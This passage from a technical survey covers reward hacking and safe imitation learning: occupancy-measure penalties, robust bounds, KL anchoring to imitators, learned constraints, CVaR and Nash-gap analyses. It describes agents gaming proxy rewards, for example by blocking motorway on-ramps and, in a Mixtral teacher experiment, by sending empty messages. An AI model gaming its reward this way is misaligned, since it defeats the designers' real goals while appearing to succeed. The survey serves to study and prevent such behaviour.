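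An agent can also maximise a reward while staying close to a trusted policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a designer who has only a proxy for the true reward. They require the two rewards to have a correlation of r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys under normal driving, but an agent that maximised it blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast while other cars waited indefinitely.

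Their bound has a short derivation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the trusted policy, whose occupancy measure is d₀. Then

proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · noise,

where the noise also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from d₀ to d can raise the average noise by at most √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of d from d₀. Rearranging gives

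true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

With r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the true reward rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 0.2, the true reward might fall. The bound applies only if the trusted policy also visits every pair that the agent visits.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². This problem is a convex MDP because √χ² is a weighted straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. Their algorithm, ORPO, estimates the divergence with a discriminator, as GAIL does.

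They compared it with the usual penalty on differences between action probabilities. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with χ² penalties (higher is better). RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model on a learned model of human judgements.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
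|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | Puts insulin cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
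| RLHF | Uses a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | – |

The glucose task shows why action penalties can fail. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but the small errors again compound, and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of action penalty can guarantee an improvement in general. In their RLHF setting, the two penalties are equivalent because a whole response counts as one action. They expect the penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

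The table shows each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a real designer would not know. In traffic, penalising only the distribution of states scored −2.18, hardly better than the trusted policy. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimise for the worst true reward that has the required correlation with the proxy. In the same units as before, the worst-case gain is

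r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the example with a proxy gain of 0.4, this bound is 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14, slightly better than the earlier guarantee of 0.125. Both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain, √((1 − r²)χ²), so they guarantee improvement in the same cases, but the policy that maximises one may not maximise the other.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's policies still visited pairs that the trusted policy rarely or never visits. In theory, this should not happen, but ORPO had not trained its discriminator enough to detect it. Longer training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no such visits, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

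Their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO. A version limited to rewards built from known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training, as we would expect.

### When the trusted policy is itself an imitation

For language models, the anchor is usually a model trained to predict human text, not the humans themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can remove the protection. A system can stay close to an imitator in KL divergence and still behave unlike the humans it imitates, because the imitator must give some probability to actions that its data do not rule out.

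They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that prefers simple explanations. For every model of the human, there is another that agrees with it until an event that has never happened before, then maximises reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second model keeps at least 2^(−20) of the first one's probability. After the event, the total KL divergence of a reward-maximising policy from the imitator is therefore at most 20 · ln 2, or about 14, however long the policy runs. More training data helps only by making new events take more bits to describe, and this effect grows extremely slowly.

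Limiting total variation instead of KL is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the flawed reward, even if the anchor policy is a perfect copy of the human.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 in one version and 20 in the other. The agents learned to send empty messages, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original model also predicted more silence. Another language model chose the original teacher over the agents in 85 per cent of comparisons at the lower limit and 89 per cent at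 the higher one. These systems are far from ideal Bayesian reasoners, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not confirm the theorem.

The proposed remedy is to use the 2021 imitator as the anchor. As long as the true demonstrator is on the imitator's shortlist, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. Sometimes no action will satisfy the limit, and the agent must ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the shortlist, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may not include a plausible account of what the human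 would do.

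## From 2018: Constraints, risk and worst cases learned from demonstrations

A limit on the distance from a trusted policy treats all departures alike, although a designer may care about only some of them. For example, a delivery driver can take any route but must keep to the speed limit. The distance limit also applies only to averages, and two drivers with the same average record can have very different worst days. Since 2018, researchers have tried to learn constraints like the speed limit, as well as attitudes to risk, from demonstrations.

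### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit ξ on the policy's expected cost:

Σ c(s, a) · d(s, a) ≤ ξ.

The left side is linear in d, so the constraint cuts the occupancy polytope along a plane and keeps one side. The remaining set is still convex, and so is the problem of finding its closest point to the expert. In the earlier example, the designer specified a constraint of this kind by allowing the learner to spend at most 0.2 of its time in B. An expert may also obey limits that nobody has specified.

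Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, give the learner a reward for the task but leave the limits implicit in the demonstrations. The learner solves

maximise r·d + H(d), subject to distance(d, d_E) ≤ δ,

where H is the causal entropy. This is a convex problem for any convex distance. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences and no cost exceeds 1, the learner's expected cost is at most δ above the expert's.

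The learner can earn more reward by using the whole allowance. Suppose the two-state expert has shares of (0.75, 0.25) because of an unstated limit of 0.25 on time in B. If the task reward is 1 in B and δ = 0.1, the best policy without the entropy term has shares of (0.70, 0.30), which breaks the limit.

In practice, their algorithm, SCOPIL, replaces the occupancy distance with the log loss on demonstrated actions. It adjusts the weight of this loss during training according to how well the learner fits the demonstrations. The loss does not directly constrain the learner in states outside the demonstrations, so the occupancy guarantee does not apply to SCOPIL.

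Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SCOPIL in a simulated maze, where the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a line or entering a circle. After learning from 40 demonstrated games, SCOPIL broke these rules 0.087 times per game on average. A method that infers a cost function broke them 1.54 times, and ordinary reinforcement learning 1.99 times. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL's average rose to 1.71. All test games began from positions in the demonstrations, so these figures do not measure how well it plays from other positions.

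### A safe set from several demonstrators

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, infer the limits by comparing demonstrators with different goals. For example, one driver turns left and another right, but both keep their distance from other cars. Their algorithm, CoCoRL, works without being given the drivers' rewards or the costs and limits they share. Its only assumptions are that every demonstrator is safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

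Let f₁, …, f_k be the demonstrators' feature expectations, and let φ be the unknown weights of one cost. For any weighted average with weights λᵢ,

φ·(Σ λᵢfᵢ) = Σ λᵢ(φ·fᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢξ = ξ.

The average is therefore safe too. The same argument works for every cost whose limit the demonstrators obey, so any policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of theirs is safe. CoCoRL describes the hull by linear inequalities and solves an ordinary constrained MDP to maximise a new reward subject to them.

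In the two-state example, suppose the true limit on time in B is 0.4, and two demonstrators spend 0 and 0.25 of their time there. A learner rewarded for time in B stops at 0.25. It could safely go further, but the data are also consistent with a limit of 0.25. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that the hull is the largest set that is certain to be safe. A third demonstrator who valued B highly would spend 0.4 of their time there and extend the hull to the whole safe set.

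This is also how CoCoRL converges to the best safe policy. If demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, their feature expectations eventually include every relevant corner of the safe set. The bound on the number of demonstrators needed is loose. For a safe set with 100 corners, it gives about 15,000 demonstrators for a 95 per cent chance of matching the best safe policy on a new reward. Safety does not depend on this number or on the demonstrators being optimal.

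Inverse reinforcement learning cannot give the same guarantee. If the limit on time in B is 0.25, the expert in our running example is the best safe policy for someone who values B. But any reward that makes this expert optimal also makes "switch, then stay in B" optimal, as shown earlier, and that policy exceeds the limit by spending 0.5 of its time in B. Lindner and colleagues also show that it may be impossible to express a shared constraint as a single penalty added to every demonstrator's reward.

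The researchers tested CoCoRL on 10 by 10 gridworlds that limited how often the agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL was consistently safe and approached the best safe return as demonstrations increased, while all the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning broke the limits. Another learner remembered the demonstrators' policies exactly and chose the best one for each new reward. It did as well as CoCoRL until the researchers removed the random moves from the environment. Its policies then became unsafe because the same policy now visited cells at different rates. CoCoRL's inequalities apply to feature expectations in any environment with the same costs and limits.

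In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of left and right turns at a junction and then drove straight on safely. It also remained safe when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones. With about 200 demonstrations, it achieved high returns. When its optimiser found no policy inside the hull, it used a default controller that stopped before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The inverse methods usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

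The researchers generated the demonstrations synthetically, under the true constraints. But real drivers sometimes speed, and a single unsafe demonstrator can extend the hull beyond the safe set.

### The same mean with a different spread

CoCoRL limits expected costs, and the same expected cost can result from many small losses or a few large ones. In the two-state example, let the reward be −1 in B and 0 in A. The three policies below have the same occupancy measure. Under each one, the agent stays in B once it gets there.

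| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Mean of the worst half of runs | Chance of ever entering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once: always stay in A, or switch immediately | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Switch with probability 1/3 at each step | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.83 | 1 |
| Stay for one step, then switch | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

These are unscaled discounted returns. A run that leaves A at step t earns −0.5ᵗ in total. In the second row, a run leaves A at step t with probability (1/3)(2/3)ᵗ, so the return has a mean of −0.5, a mean square of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15.

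The occupancy measure determines the mean of the return, but not its spread or which policy is riskiest. The coin toss has the largest variance, but it is the only policy that sometimes avoids B altogether. Replacing a mixed policy with a stationary one, as Syed and colleagues do, keeps the mean return the same but doubles the chance of entering B in this example.

Two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure act identically in every state they visit, so their returns have the same distribution. Risk is therefore a problem for occupancy matching when the match is only approximate, or when the expert or the learner uses a mixed policy or takes past events into account. The finite-trials objection described earlier concerns nonlinear objectives, but here the issue arises even with a simple reward if more than the mean return matters.

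### Matching the expert's worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average result in the worst fraction α of runs. The fourth column of the table above shows CVaR at level 0.5. Santara and colleagues added this measure to GAIL in *RAIL* (2017). In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues object that RAIL compares the learner's worst runs with the expert's average, and so ignores how much risk the expert takes.

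They prove that the gap in CVaR can be δ/α or more even when the Wasserstein distance between the two occupancy measures is at most δ. For example, if all of the learner's extra cost falls in the worst 5 per cent of runs, the average cost of those runs rises 20 times as much as the overall average.

Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, trains the learner to minimise its expected cost while keeping its CVaR no worse than the expert's. The cost is unknown, so an adversary chooses it, as in GAIL. CVaR is the mean cost after runs are reweighted, with no run's probability rising by more than a factor of 1/α. Each policy therefore has a set of reweighted occupancy measures. The method compares the learner's set with the expert's by searching for a reweighting of the learner's runs that no permitted reweighting of the expert's runs can match.

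Suppose the learner tosses the coin described in the table and the expert switches with probability 1/3. At α = 0.5, reweighting can raise the learner's share of time in B to 0.5, but it can raise the expert's share only to 0.42. The method detects this difference, which plain occupancy matching misses.

A mixture of two policies can exceed a CVaR limit that each policy satisfies, which cannot happen with a limit on expected cost. Suppose one policy costs 2 in every run, and another costs 4 in a quarter of its runs and nothing in the rest. Each has an average cost of 2 in the worst half of its runs, so each satisfies a CVaR limit of 2 at that level. In an equal mixture, an eighth of all runs cost 4 and half cost 2, so the worst half averages 2.5 and the mixture exceeds the limit. CoCoRL's convex hull is therefore not guaranteed to be safe under CVaR limits.

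Lacotte and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks with added noise, using 100 expert recordings. The table shows the average score in the worst 30 per cent of runs, with costs converted to scores so that higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 | −1,527 | −1,419 |
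| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL did best on every task, but its lead over RAIL exceeded the margins of error only on CartPole. Lacotte and colleagues claim a significant advantage only after selecting the ten best policies from the last 100 rounds separately for each measure. This selection favours a method whose results fluctuate. None of the learners came close to the expert on Pendulum. Learning about the worst runs takes more data, because most recordings contain little information about them.

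### Matching the whole distribution of returns

CVaR describes only one part of the return distribution. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes matching the whole distribution. It measures mismatch by the Wasserstein distance between the expert's and the learner's return distributions. If this distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α. The paper mainly assumes that the learner knows the expert's reward but not the expert's attitude to risk.

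A policy that looks only at the current state and the time may be unable to match the expert's distribution of total reward. Suppose the expert first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then reaches the same state in either case and chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A cautious expert chooses 1 only after receiving 0, so the total is always 1. A learner that cannot remember the first reward must choose 1 with a fixed probability q. Its total is 0 with probability (1 − q)/2 and 2 with probability q/2, so the Wasserstein distance from the expert is 0.5 for every q, including q = 1/2, where the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

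Lazzati and Metelli therefore let the policy also depend on the reward collected so far. They prove that such a policy can always reproduce the expert's distribution of returns. The number of possible reward totals can grow exponentially with the length H of a run, so they round each reward to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ.

Their first algorithm, RS-BC, is behaviour cloning with this running total added to the state. The second, RS-KT, also uses the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's distribution of returns from the recordings, then looks for an occupancy measure in the enlarged MDP whose distribution of returns is closest to that estimate. The final state and running total determine the return, so the distribution of returns is linear in the occupancy measure. The search is a linear program, so the problem is convex again.

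The number of recordings that RS-KT needs grows as H²/ε² and does not depend on the number of states or actions, because RS-KT matches the expert's returns under one known reward rather than the expert's actions. Its behaviour may be quite different from the expert's. RS-KT therefore gives up the main attraction of occupancy matching, a guarantee that holds when preferences are unspecified.

In simulations with 50 small random MDPs and experts who remembered the past, the average error of ordinary cloning levelled off at 0.068, even with 10,000 recordings, while the errors of RS-BC and RS-KT fell to 0.005 and 0.011. When the expert used only the state and time, ordinary cloning did best. In MDPs with 300 states, RS-BC still had an error of 0.166 after 10,000 recordings, while RS-KT's initial estimate of the expert's distribution had an error of 0.008.

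If the reward is unknown, the learner has to match the distribution of returns for every possible reward. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a polynomial number of recordings is enough when the transitions are known, but they have no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A learner can also go wrong by misunderstanding what the expert wanted. Huang and colleagues, in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), choose the policy with the best return under the worst reward that is consistent with the experts' behaviour:

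maximise over d: min over r in R of r·d,

where R is the set of consistent rewards. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so this is a convex problem. It resembles the game of 2007, but the demonstrations now determine which rewards the adversary may choose.

In one experiment, the learner faced a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right without knowing the reward for passing either. Expert A had acted well with only the blue block present and had kept to the right. A learner that saw only this expert avoided both blocks, because it had no evidence that the yellow one was harmless. Expert B had acted well with only the yellow block present and had also gone to the right. After seeing both experts, the learner moved over a wider range and went further right.

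Optimizing for the worst case can greatly reduce expected return, because it doesn't account for how likely each reward is. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is almost certainly 1 in A and 0 in B, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is 0 in A and 4 in B. A learner that always stays in A has a scaled return of almost exactly 1 on average, but 0 in the worst case. The worst-case method spends 0.2 of its time in B and gets a scaled return of 0.8 under either reward, so it gives up about a fifth of the expected return to guard against a very unlikely reward.

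*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) takes the probabilities into account. The method, BROIL, starts with a probability distribution over rewards, usually one inferred from the demonstrations, and maximises

λ · (mean return) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the return), with λ between 0 and 1.

This objective takes the mean and the CVaR over possible rewards, whereas risk-sensitive GAIL takes them over runs. For each reward r, the policy's expected return is r·d, which is linear in d, so the objective is concave in d. With a finite list of rewards, maximizing it is a linear program.

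Suppose the unlikely reward in the example has a probability of 0.1, and α = 0.2. Always staying in A has a mean return of 0.9, but an average of 0.5 over the worst 20% of the probability mass. Spending 0.2 of the time in B gives 0.8 on both measures. BROIL spends this time in B if λ is below 0.75 and always stays in A if λ is above that. If the unlikely reward instead has a probability of one in a million, BROIL always stays in A, whatever the value of λ. The user still has to choose λ and α.

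The 2020 paper reports better overall performance than both a worst-case method and one that ignores risk. The main obstacle is obtaining the distribution over rewards, because standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve an MDP repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to policies trained by gradient steps. It infers the distribution from preferences between demonstrations using Bayesian REX, a faster method. On a task with ambiguous preferences, the new method scored 8.4 on one measure, compared with 1.6 for Bayesian REX alone.

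### When the environment changes

An expert's policy may achieve nothing useful in a different environment, so the learner has to infer the expert's goal. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) distinguish three ways to deal with the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The learner can pick any one of them, which often fails. It can minimise its largest possible shortfall across these rewards, which may be overcautious and is generally hard to compute. Or it can minimise its average shortfall across them.

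The last option is simple because returns are linear in the reward. The shortfall under reward r is the best achievable return minus r·d, and only r·d depends on the learner. Minimising the average shortfall therefore means planning with the average reward.

The average depends on how we weight the rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli choose a different range of rewards, which gives every deterministic policy equal weight. For an optimal, deterministic expert, the average reward is then, after rescaling:

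- 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits
- 0 for every other action in those states
- 1 divided by the number of actions, for all actions in unvisited states

Planning with this reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward, but in a new environment it mostly repeats the expert's actions. Suppose the two-state expert always chooses "stay" in A, and the two actions have swapped effects in the new environment. The average reward is 1 for "stay" in A, 0 for "switch" in A and 0.5 for either action in B. The best policy for this reward always chooses "stay", so it goes back and forth between the states. If the expert wanted to be in A, the learner should have chosen "switch" there.

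Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a grid where the arrow commands had reversed effects. Their learner tried to repeat the expert's commands, and behaved much like the policy whose occupancy measure in the new environment was closest to the expert's in the original one. They compared behaviour rather than return under a true reward. A learner cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the expert valued the command "right" or being on the right, because in the original environment one always led to the other. It needs further evidence, such as demonstrations in a second environment.

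### When other agents respond

Other agents can also take an imitator into situations the expert never encountered. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) study imitation of several experts whose policies form a Nash equilibrium, so no expert can gain by changing policy alone. They measure the learned policies by the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone.

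Even if the imitators match the joint occupancy measure exactly, the gap can be proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible gap. Suppose player 1 could take a side road, but never does because player 2 would block it. The recordings show neither the side road nor the block, so an imitator of player 2 may let player 1 through. If player 1 then earns 1 per step from step 2 onwards, instead of nothing, the gain at γ = 0.99 is 0.99²/0.01, or about 98. A single imitator that matches its expert exactly never reaches a state the expert doesn't visit, but in a game another player can take it there.

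If the experts visit every state, matching their state-action shares exactly recovers their policies everywhere, and the gap is zero. Matching only the state shares is not enough, because different joint actions can produce the same state shares but very different rewards.

When the match is only approximate, even calculating the smallest gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Bergerault and colleagues do obtain a simple upper bound when each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. If the cloned policies of n players have an action error of at most e each, the gap is at most

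2ne/(1 − γ)².

For two players with e = 0.002 and γ = 0.99, this is 80, compared with a largest possible gap of 200. Many everyday conventions do not meet the condition, such as driving on the right, which is best only if other drivers do the same. For these, the bound needs an extra term for how much a player's best response changes when the others make small mistakes. In some games, a very small mistake changes the best response completely.
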